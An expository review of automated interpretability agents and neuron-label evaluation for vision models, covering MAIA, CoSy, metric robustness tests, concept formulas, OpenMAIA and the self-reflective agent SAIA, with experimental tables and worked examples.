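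DALL-E 3 clearly improved the results on ResNet-152 and CLIP but not on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues think this suggests that the quality of MAIA's tools limits its performance more than its skill in using them does. But DALL-E 3 also generates the images for the predictive test in the published paper, so part of the gain could come from MAIA having experimented with the same kind of images used to score it.

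### Choosing neurons in a dog-breed classifier

The researchers argue that labelling tests cover only part of what MAIA can do, because auditing a model often requires new experiments. Their largest practical test used the dog-breed classifier, whose training pictures usually show each breed against a particular background.

The classifier is a ResNet-18, and the pictures come from Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog images. The test pictures pair breeds with different backgrounds than the training pictures do, so a classifier that has learned to use snow as a sign of one breed will make mistakes.

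To narrow down the 512 neurons in the classifier's final layer, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the breed from a weighted sum of activations. An L1 penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, leaving 50 neurons. MAIA investigated each one and labeled 22 as responding to a single breed regardless of background. The researchers then trained a new logistic regression on those 22, still using pictures in which breed and background were linked.

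For comparison, MILAN captioned the same 50 neurons, and the researchers kept the 23 whose captions described dogs instead of backgrounds. They repeated this with captions that GPT-4V wrote from fixed exemplars. They also tried random sets of 22 neurons and L1 selection on balanced data, in which breed and background were no longer linked.

| How the neurons were chosen | Number | Balanced data | Test accuracy |
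|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons, original classifier | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| L1 selection | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| L1 selection | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| At random from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| GPT-4V captions of fixed exemplars | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| MILAN captions | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| MAIA's experiments | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| L1 selection | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| L1 selection | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

Using only the neurons MAIA chose removed about two-fifths of the original classifier's errors, and only L1 selection of 22 neurons on balanced data did better. Random sets of the same size did worse than the original classifier, as did the 23 neurons GPT-4V chose, so using fewer neurons does not explain the gain. The methods that used balanced data needed 320 pictures with the misleading link removed. MAIA had no such pictures, but it could generate them.

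MAIA scored 0.837 and GPT-4V with fixed exemplars scored 0.690, although both used the same model. This gap is the most direct evidence that experiments help. If a neuron's exemplars all show one breed on snow, no captioner can tell from them whether the neuron depends on the breed or the snow. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different surroundings, and when the exemplars shared a background, it checked whether the neuron depended on that background.

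The gap between MAIA and GPT-4V might be smaller in other tests, for several reasons. MAIA's prompt asked whether each neuron was tied to one breed or to something else, and listed the breeds and environments in the training pictures. GPT-4V only captioned the exemplars, and the researchers decided afterwards which captions counted as being about dogs. Nobody asked GPT-4V MAIA's question about a fixed set of exemplars. If asked, it might have flagged neurons whose exemplars all shared a background, although it could not have tested those neurons.

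The results also vary too much to support conclusions from small differences in accuracy. MILAN's captions led to an accuracy 0.096 higher than GPT-4V's, almost twice MAIA's lead over MILAN, although GPT-4V is the stronger model. Accuracy varied by about ±0.05 across the 100 random sets, and the table reports only one selection by MAIA for one trained classifier. Repeating the experiment with new runs and several classifiers would show how much of MAIA's lead over MILAN is reliable.

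The dataset also suited MAIA's tools. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the Spawrious images, and MAIA used v1.5 to make its test images, so these probably looked much like the classifier's training images. That would not be true of medical scans, for example. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can separate two linked cues when it knows what kind of link to look for, but weaker evidence that experiments help when the agent has to discover the link on its own.

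### Looking for biases in ImageNet classes

MAIA also searched for biases in the probabilities that ResNet-152 gives to ImageNet classes. The prompt suggested looking for differences in gender, ethnicity, context and breed. For some classes, such as "flagpole", MAIA found no bias.

Rott Shaham and colleagues call the search exploratory and say it revealed only broad categories of failure. They did not score its findings against known biases, so it is unclear how many of the findings are real or how many biases MAIA missed. A low probability could also mean Stable Diffusion drew the object badly.

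### Conclusions from a single image

In one case, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any exemplar did. It then stopped testing too early and gave an overly specific description based on that scene.

The researchers call this confirmation bias. An underwater picture is also blue, dimly lit and often full of plants or fish, and any of these could have caused the activation. MAIA could have tested these alternatives with a few more images, such as a blue wall or a fish on a plate.

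Rott Shaham and colleagues warned in the preprint that MAIA also needs human guidance to avoid drawing conclusions from small samples. If activations for different images from the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two single images has a standard error of about 2.8, so a gap of 2 between "dog" and "cat" could easily be due to chance. With ten images of each, the standard error falls to 0.9.

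### Images that do not match the request

The image tools do not always follow MAIA's instructions, and the researchers report that such errors sometimes led it to the wrong conclusion. InstructPix2Pix may leave an object in place, remove the wrong one, or change too much or too little of the picture. It has trouble with edits that depend on the relative positions of objects, and with unusual ones such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion can attach a property to the wrong object, and it can add or omit things. It is also unreliable with prompts that exclude something, such as "a flagpole without a flag".

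An unnoticed failed edit can mislead MAIA about what activates a neuron. Suppose MAIA tries to replace the dog on the sofa with a cushion, but the dog stays. The activation remains near 7.6, which looks like evidence that the neuron can activate without a dog. If the edit removes the dog but also changes the sofa, either change could have caused a drop in activation. MAIA can inspect the masked result or ask the separate instance of GPT-4V to describe it, but the mask hides everything outside the most active region. A safer procedure would be to describe the whole edited image first and discard it if the requested change is missing.

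The flagpole example also matters for the bias search, because if Stable Diffusion adds a flag to nearly every flagpole, MAIA cannot test how the classifier treats bare ones. Its report of uniform behaviour for that class might then reflect a lack of variety in the images.

Better commercial generators would reduce these errors, but Rott Shaham and colleagues say the generators' cost and request limits made them impractical.

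### Dependence on GPT-4V and human checking

The same costs and limits apply to GPT-4V. The researchers found that freely available VLMs performed far worse as the backbone, although early experiments suggested that fine-tuning (further training on the task) might help. *Beyond Top Activations* reported similar trouble in 2025 with three open models, which could not write working code for MAIA and lost track of images in long prompts. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* had a shortened MAIA prompt for open models that run locally and an instruction for the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

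Even with a reliable backbone and accurate images, MAIA's labels would rest on a limited number of tests. Rott Shaham and colleagues state that its explanations do not formally verify how a model will behave. They recommend that people supervise MAIA and check its work for confirmation bias and faulty images.

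## Independent tests of labels and exemplars, 2024 and 2025

MAIA's predictive test ranks labels against one another, so its scores can't be compared with those in other papers. The older methods also came with their own tests. In 2024, Kopf and colleagues introduced CoSy (Concept Synthesis) to score any label for any vision neuron in the same way. In 2025, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested the scores used to judge labels, and most of them, including both of CoSy's, could not reliably distinguish a correct label from one that was too broad or too narrow.

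### Scoring a label with generated images

CoSy turns a label into pictures and checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. Stable Diffusion XL generates 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The control images are the validation set of the dataset used to train the target model.

The first score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If *a* is the activation on one of *n* control images and *b* the activation on one of *m* generated images, then

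AUC = Σ Σ 1[*a* < *b*] / (*n* × *m*)

The sums cover every pair of a control image and a generated image. The bracket is 1 if the generated image has the higher activation and 0 otherwise, so the AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect label gives 1.

The second score is the mean activation difference (MAD), which also takes the size of the gap into account:

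MAD = (mean of *b* − mean of *a*) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the control activations.

Suppose the label for the invented neuron is "dog". Four generated images have activations of 8.3, 7.9, 7.6 and 3.8, the last from a badly drawn dog. Five control photographs have activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 5.9, the last from a train. The first three generated images have higher activations than all five controls, and the fourth has a higher activation than four of them, so the AUC is (15 + 4)/20, or 0.95. The means are 6.9 for the generated images and 1.5 for the controls, and the controls' standard deviation is 2.47, so the MAD is (6.9 − 1.5)/2.47, or about 2.2.

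If an ordinary photograph with an activation of 0.4 replaced the train, the AUC would rise only to 1, but the MAD would jump to about 25 because the control activations would hardly vary. MAD is therefore better for comparing labels for the same neuron than for comparing neurons.

To check the scores, Kopf and colleagues used 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the correct names and close to zero for the random ones. Regenerating the images with different random seeds made almost no difference. But random class names are easy to reject, and the check didn't include near misses, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs.

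### Which methods did better than chance

The main comparison covered MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which uses labelled photographs and picks the label whose photographs the neuron's activations best separate from the rest, as measured by AUC. INVERT can also combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, but in this comparison it used single labels.

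Kopf and colleagues scored labels for 50 randomly chosen neurons in the second-to-last layer of six models. Each cell gives the average AUC, then the average MAD.

| Target model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
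| DINO, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did well on most models, and MILAN was often close to chance. INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by that measure, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge. Three of CoSy's authors had also worked on INVERT. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT each have a clearly higher AUC on one of the two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINO. On the other four models, their AUCs are within 0.03 of each other, which is probably too close to rank them from 50 neurons. Zaigrajew and colleagues later used CoSy to evaluate LINE, which, like CoSy, generates images of candidate concepts and so may have a similar advantage.

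MILAN's labels included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues think this lowered MILAN's scores, but they also argue that a good label should be easy for people to understand. "Nothing" is useless by that standard, though "white areas" could be correct.

CoSy's prompt wording may also have lowered MILAN's scores. In MAIA's predictive test, where GPT-4 first turned each label into several concrete prompts, MILAN's labels for the last layers of ResNet-152 did much better than the control images. The two tests used different target models and neurons, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

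In ResNet-18, scores generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, more clearly by MAD than by AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT still scored much higher than MILAN and FALCON (the 2023 method that uses contrasting images), whose AUCs were around 0.5. FALCON normally labels only neurons that meet its thresholds, and only 7 neurons in the second layer, 5 in the third and 15 in the fourth did. The researchers set the thresholds to zero to sample 50 neurons per layer, so FALCON was scored on many neurons it would usually skip. However, it also scored lower than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the neurons it would normally label.

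The low scores in early layers could be due to the labels or to the generated images. For several neurons in the second layer, visualisations suggested simple patterns, but the methods mostly produced labels for more complicated things. Even a correct label for a simple pattern might score badly if the image model could not draw that pattern in isolation.

Generating images for three labels took about 12 minutes on three graphics processors. At that rate, scoring three methods on 50 neurons would take about 10 hours.

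### Comparing two lists

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by CLIP-Dissect's two developers and a colleague, describes almost all tests of neuron labels as comparisons between two lists. One list contains the neuron's activation on each image. The other records whether each image shows the labeled concept, according to crowd workers, existing annotations, another model or the prompt that generated the image. A metric measures how well the lists match. The paper fits 19 earlier methods into this framework and compares 18 metrics.

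Researchers often ask crowd workers whether a label fits a neuron's exemplars. In the framework's terms, this test measures recall (the share of activating images that show the concept) but not precision (the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron).

The paper gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". Here, the IoU is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

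| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because all three activating images show animals. Precision gives "cat" a perfect score even though the neuron also activates on dogs. Only IoU ranks "pet" alone in first place.

### Tests with missing and extra labels

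The paper turns this example into two tests that any metric should pass. Both start with a neuron's correct concept and a list of the images that show it, then change the list in a way that should lower the score. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the images, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random other images until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

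The researchers ran the tests on neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90 per cent of cases in every test. The table gives the share of cases with such a drop for the real neurons.

| Metric | Example of use | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
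|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | crowd ratings of exemplars | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | generated images | 46% | 100% | fails |
| AUC as in CoSy | CoSy, INVERT | 53% | 100% | fails |
| MAD | CoSy | 60% | 99% | fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL | 88% | 60% | fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | Linear Explanations | 99% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 94% | 100% | passes |
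| F1 score | Huang and colleagues' audit | 94% | 100% | passes |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity also passed, as did the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. The paper calls CoSy's version of AUC "inverse AUC" and uses "AUC" for a version that swaps the roles of the neuron and the concept. The swapped version fails the other test because it favours labels that are too broad.

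Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron activates on a share γ of all images and matches its concept perfectly. Removing half of the concept's images from the list moves them into the control group, where they tie with those still on the list. If each tie counts as half a win, CoSy's version of AUC falls by γ/(2(2 − γ)). For a concept that appears in a tenth of the images, the drop is 0.026. For one ImageNet class, which makes up a thousandth of the validation set, it is 0.00025, far too small to notice. IoU falls by 0.5 however rare the concept is.

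Unlike CoSy, these tests do not divide the MAD by the standard deviation of the control activations. This matters little for choosing between labels, because CoSy uses the same control images for every label. For a given neuron, both CoSy scores depend only on how strongly the generated images activate it, so a narrower label scores lower only if its images activate the neuron less.

The invented neuron illustrates the effect. Suppose that 10,000 of its 50,000 photographs show animals, including 2,000 dogs, of which 100 are poodles. Another 200 photographs show trains, and one of the 15 exemplars is a poodle. Poodles activate the neuron as much as other dogs do, and generated images activate it as much as photographs do. The prompt "dog or train" produces equal numbers of dogs and trains, and a fifth of the images generated for "animal" show dogs. For IoU, every dog and train counts as activating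 the neuron.

| Label (invented data) | Recall on exemplars | CoSy's AUC | IoU on all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Dog or train | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

People who saw only the exemplars could not choose between the last three labels. CoSy would give "animal" a low score, but it would score "poodle" as highly as "dog", and both slightly higher than the complete label, because trains activate the neuron less than dogs do. An agent could therefore raise its score slightly by leaving trains out of its label.

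IoU ranks the labels correctly here only because the cut-off for an activating image is low enough to include the trains. If only the top 0.5 per cent of photographs counted, all 250 would show dogs. "Dog" would then score 0.13 and "dog or train" 0.11. Correlation doesn't use a cut-off. If every dog gives an activation of 8, every train 5.9 and everything else 0.4, the correlation is 0.97 for "dog" and almost 1 for "dog or train".

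### Why generated images favour narrow labels

Switching CoSy to a better metric would not be enough, because CoSy does not label every image that shows the concept. It counts an image as a dog only if the generator made it from the prompt "dog", so it treats real dogs in the control set as images without dogs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that AUC and MAD suit this kind of test because missing image labels barely affect them. For the same reason, they cannot detect a neuron label that is too narrow. The paper classes MAIA's predictive test as closely related to MAD.

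One solution is to measure precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, then combine the two into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for language models. Another is to have a separate model judge whether each image, including the control images, shows the concept.

The tests also help explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in high-scoring explanations. Half the passages used to compute each score were those that most activated the neuron. This makes the score resemble recall, so an explanation that is too broad can still score well.

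In a second comparison, the researchers used neurons with known concepts, mostly in output layers, and checked whether each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and IoU 0.81. CoSy's version of AUC averaged 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as IoU, although it had failed the missing-labels test. Output neurons may differ from hidden ones, and the researchers warn against relying too heavily on this comparison.

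A metric that passes both tests can still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passed, but when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons, its score in the second comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The other metrics' scores did not change. The researchers recommend correlation instead, which is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting the averages.

### The activations below the exemplars

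A better metric does not help if nobody proposes the right label, and most methods take their proposals from exemplars. Oikarinen and Weng found that the share of a ResNet-50 neuron's effect on the model's output that comes from its highest activations depends on the layer:

| Images with the highest activations | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% |
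| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

In the first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly over all images, so exemplars are little help in understanding what the neuron does for the model. They are more useful in the last block, where the top 10% of images account for about 40% of the effect. The measure may overstate the role of weak activations, but even if the share from the other 90% of images were halved, those images would still account for a large part of the effect.

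To cover the whole range, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One formula begins 2.41 × "coral reef" + 2.01 × "coelenterate" + 1.85 × "digital clock". If an image certainly shows a digital clock and none of the formula's other concepts, its predicted activation is 1.85. A program estimates how likely each candidate concept is to appear in each image, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. It then adds concepts to the formula one at a time, up to a maximum of ten, and stops sooner if another would barely improve the predictions.

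The researchers scored these formulas by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on 10,000 held-out images. In the last block of ResNet-50, the average was 0.38 for formulas using SigLIP and 0.29 for those using existing labels, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. The comparison favours the formulas because they contain four or five concepts on average and a program fits them to activations. A related SigLIP model also made the predictions. When the researchers used a CLIP model to make them, the average for the SigLIP formulas dropped to 0.30 but remained ahead.

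CLIP-Dissect's result was very different under CoSy, where its labels for the same layer of ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 0.95. The two results can both be right, because images of the labelled concept usually activate the neuron more than random photographs do, but knowing whether an image shows the concept does little to predict most of the neuron's activations.

The formulas also leave much of the neurons' behavior unexplained. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the classifier's loss changed. A perfect prediction would score 1, and using the neuron's average activation for every image would score 0. The best formulas averaged 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the low scores could come from flaws in the formulas or in the model making the predictions, but they suspect that many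 neurons have no short description.

The practical difficulty for an agent is choosing what to test. For the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs, the exemplars would show snow and skiing, so the agent would have no reason to test dogs. More experiments on snow would only add support for an incomplete label.

Sampling images from the whole activation range could help. Oikarinen and Weng chart some neurons by dividing the range from zero to the highest activation into eight equal bands. If the invented neuron's highest activation is 10, the trains at 5.9 fall in the band from 5 to 6.25. All the dogs activate the neuron more than the trains do, so if most dogs are above 6.25, nearly every image in that band will be a train. Five images from each band, 40 in total, would probably reveal the second concept, which a larger random sample could easily miss.

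Some neurons have no meaningful exemplars, but a ranking still produces 15 images for them. In ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, every neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined in the last block was dead, with an activation below 0.01 on every image. They could delete the block without affecting accuracy. In two other vision transformers, 5 to 7 per cent of the neurons they examined were dead. A labelling program should check for dead neurons first, because an agent might otherwise run many experiments to explain an arbitrary set of photographs.

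### Exemplars from a different dataset

Exemplars also depend on which images the program searches. If it searched street scenes without dogs, all 15 exemplars for the invented neuron might show trains. "Train" would then seem as convincing a label as "dog" did before, although the neuron had not changed.

The most direct evidence comes from language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in BERT. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another. The 2025 paper attributes this partly to the choice of dataset and partly to looking only at the inputs with the highest activations. A neuron with several roles could show a different one in each dataset without any of the labels being entirely wrong.

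For vision models, the evidence is more indirect. CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for fewer than half of the dog neurons when it searched CIFAR-100, which has no dogs. The wrong labels could be identified because these were output neurons with known classes, which hidden neurons don't have.

Oikarinen and Weng also cite research showing that people can manipulate explanations based only on a neuron's highest activations.

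*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends checking labels on more than one dataset and scoring them on images that weren't used to write them. To follow this advice, an agent would search at least two collections for exemplars and keep a third for the final test. Generated images can fill some gaps in a collection, but only for concepts the agent requests.

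## Open-weight backbones and self-checking agents, 2025

MAIA depended on GPT-4V, a proprietary model, and it sometimes stopped at the first answer that looked convincing. Two projects from 2025 each addressed one of these problems. OpenMAIA uses open-source models. The Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA) keeps a proprietary backbone but must test its conclusion on new images before stopping. All five of OpenMAIA's authors also worked on SAIA.

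### Open models as backbones

Camuñas, Li and colleagues presented OpenMAIA at a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, it gives its multimodal language model the same kinds of tools as MAIA.

One reason to use open models is that companies can withdraw proprietary ones. *AnyBottle* reran an older method for comparison but had to substitute GPT-4o-mini for the original model, which OpenAI had retired.

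A proprietary backbone is harder to replace in some roles than in others. *Beyond Top Activations* reports attempts to run MAIA on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and CogVLM2-19B. These models wrote faulty code, lost track of images and accepted only one image at a time, while MAIA often has to compare 15 exemplars.

The same researchers had no such trouble with Describe-and-Dissect, where the language model only summarises captions. They replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They noted that the method's developers had already found the older Llama 2 better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at this task and about as good as GPT-4 Turbo. LINE, a search loop from 2026, also uses Llama 3.1 8B and gives it only text.

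Open models had therefore caught up on summarising text by 2025, but these results do not show the same for agents that write code and compare images. The three that failed were small models from 2024, so larger or newer ones may do better. *AnyBottle*'s shortened MAIA prompt for local models suggests that some could at least complete a run by 2026. To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers would have to score labels from open and closed backbones on the same neurons.

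Image generation is less of an obstacle. SAIA's image tools include Flux.1-dev, an open-weight text-to-image model. SAIA's developers ran all their experiments on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, though they still paid for access to the language models.

### Which attributes affect a model's output

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) studies a model's outputs instead of its hidden neurons. The agent, SAIA, starts with a concept the model is supposed to recognise, such as a vase, and looks for other attributes that raise or lower the model's score for that concept. If a classifier gives vases higher scores when they hold flowers, it relies partly on the flowers.

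SAIA's first loop is much like MAIA's and uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone. Variables from one experiment's code remain available in the next. SAIA can also edit the exemplars, which the version of MAIA in the 2024 appendix could not do. SAIA's instructions include an example that averages the scores of five images from the same prompt to reduce noise.

### The second loop

When the first loop produces a conclusion, SAIA checks it as follows:

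1. A separate language-model instance reads the conclusion, for example that a classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings. It writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include a teddy bear, but only the first ten include an educational setting.
2. Flux.1-dev generates the images, and the target model scores them.
3. SAIA compares the mean scores of the two groups. If the gap is large enough, it returns the conclusion and stops. Li and colleagues set the required gap by experiment.
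4. If the gap is too small, SAIA reviews the 20 images with their prompts and scores, along with the ten photographs from its dataset that score highest.
5. It groups all the high-scoring images, including any that should have scored low, and looks for what they share. It then writes new hypotheses and returns to the first loop.

In the teddy bear example, the highest scores came from images of children interacting with the bear, so SAIA changed its explanation from educational settings to child interaction. The review prompt attributes the old conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier for the backbone to reject.

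SAIA can repeat the process for up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

This check would catch a mistake that CoSy misses on the invented dog neuron. For the label "dogs on grass", CoSy compares the neuron's response to dogs on grass (about 8.2) with its response to ordinary photographs (mostly near 0.4). SAIA would compare dogs on grass with dogs in other places (about 7.6), and the small gap would show that grass hardly matters. However, every test image would contain a dog, so the check would never reveal that the neuron also responds to trains.

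### Models with planted dependencies

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models that each depend on a known attribute. Each combines two existing models, much as MAIA's synthetic neurons do. Grounding DINO detects the object, and a second model checks for the attribute. The second model is SigLIP for attributes such as colour or background, and FairFace, a face classifier, for age and gender.

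If Grounding DINO finds no object, the combined model returns a low random score. Otherwise, its score for image *x* is

score(*x*) = *O*(*x*) if the attribute is present, and (1 − α) × *O*(*x*) if it is absent

where *O*(*x*) is the object detector's score and α is the strength of the dependency. The paper describes α as the factor that multiplies the score, but it also treats higher values as stronger dependencies, so 1 − α is the likeliest reading. With α at 0.9, a bird detector that relies on beaches might give a bird 0.8 on a beach and 0.08 in a forest. With α at 0.5, the second score would be 0.4.

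The benchmark covers 18 kinds of dependency, including five colours, two materials and six settings. Thirty models rely on stereotypical age or gender associations, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. Another 30, which Li and colleagues call counterfactual, reverse these associations to test whether SAIA can find unexpected dependencies.

### What self-reflection added

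The main measure is predictiveness. A language model reads an explanation and writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and the measure is the share that the explanation predicts correctly. Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three baselines:

- a MILAN-style method that explains the model from a fixed set of exemplars
- a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone but no second loop
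- ten separate runs of that agent, from which they kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over successive rounds, came close to that of the true descriptions and exceeded all three baselines. The most useful comparison is with ten separate runs of the simpler agent, because they give that agent more attempts. SAIA still did better, so feedback from failed predictions seems to help more than starting again.

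However, predictiveness is almost the same measure that SAIA uses to decide when to stop, so the comparison favours SAIA. In a second test, GPT-4 saw the true description and chose which of two explanations matched it better. For models with α at 0.9, it chose SAIA's explanation over each baseline's in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no preference. SAIA's lead is modest, even over the MILAN-style method, which runs no experiments.

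### Models with two dependencies

Li and colleagues also built ten models that depend on two attributes. Five of them, such as a bench detector that requires wooden benches on a beach, give a high score only if both attributes are present. The other five require only one of the two. The table shows how many models each agent explained.

| Planted dependency | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
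|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes required | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both attributes required | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Either attribute is enough | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Either attribute is enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A partial answer fails SAIA's check when the model requires both attributes. For example, if SAIA concludes only that the detector prefers wooden benches, most of the images that should score high will show wooden benches away from a beach and will score low.

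When either attribute is enough, a conclusion that names only one can pass the self-check. Suppose the detector gives every bench 0.8 and α is 0.9. The conclusion is again "wooden benches", but one of the ten metal benches meant to score low is on a beach. That image scores 0.8 and the other nine score 0.08, for a mean of 0.15. The wooden benches average 0.8, so the gap is still large even though one image scored high because of the missing attribute. SAIA would be more likely to find that attribute if a rule made it investigate every high-scoring image in the low group.

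Li and colleagues suggest that the agents do badly on these models because they stop after finding one attribute. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five models. They also report that SAIA sometimes settled on something that occurs alongside the real attributes. For the detector that accepts either wooden benches or beaches, it answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

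Five models of each kind are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The either-or results still matter for neuron labelling, because polysemantic neurons pose the same problem.

### Dependencies in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then used SAIA on two widely used models. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. For a YOLOv8 object detector trained for autonomous driving, it concluded that the model relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and responded more strongly to bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

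They checked these findings on real photographs. Each cell shows the average score with the attribute, followed by the average without it.

| Model and concept | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
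| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the gaps have the same direction in both kinds of image, but their sizes change. For CLIP, the gap for teachers falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the gap for wine glasses from 0.06 to 0.01. For YOLOv8, the gaps are much larger on real photographs. The crosswalk and the angle may not be the only causes, since photographs with and without a crosswalk can also differ in how large or visible the pedestrian is. Adding or removing the crosswalk in the same photograph would be a stronger test.

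A dependency is also not necessarily a fault. A model may rely on a classroom to recognize a teacher because little else in a picture identifies one. A driving system that misses pedestrians away from crosswalks would be more serious. Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to judge which dependencies are faults.

### Whether the check removes confirmation bias

Rott Shaham and colleagues observed MAIA basing a label on a single underwater scene. SAIA's second loop makes this kind of mistake less likely because it would test the label on ten new underwater scenes. The backbone cannot control how the target model scores these scenes, so the scores can show that a label is wrong even when the backbone has high confidence in it.

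But language models still determine what gets tested. The same backbone proposes an explanation, interprets the failures and suggests the next explanation. A separate instance writes the prompts for the check. This instance is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model as the backbone, according to the main text, but GPT-4o according to the appendix. Even if a different model writes the prompts, they are based on SAIA's conclusion, so an alternative explanation that SAIA has not proposed may never be tested.

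SAIA's explanations of the counterfactual models improved over the rounds but remained less predictive than its explanations of the stereotypical models. Li and colleagues say the backbone's expectations may limit its hypotheses and introduce confirmation bias, which they consider a likely reason for the lower scores.

The image generator is also biased, and almost always drew a man when given the prompt "a person wearing a tie". To test how much this matters, the researchers varied the ratio of men to women in the generated images while SAIA studied a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. SAIA found the dependency at every ratio they tried, but it needed more rounds when most images showed men, because it had fewer chances to see the score fall for a woman.

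In another experiment, half of SAIA's image prompts were replaced with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80 per cent of the affected trials, and often ignored the bad images or edited an exemplar instead. It is therefore fairly good at noticing images that obviously do not match a prompt, but a plausible picture with a hidden bias is harder to detect.

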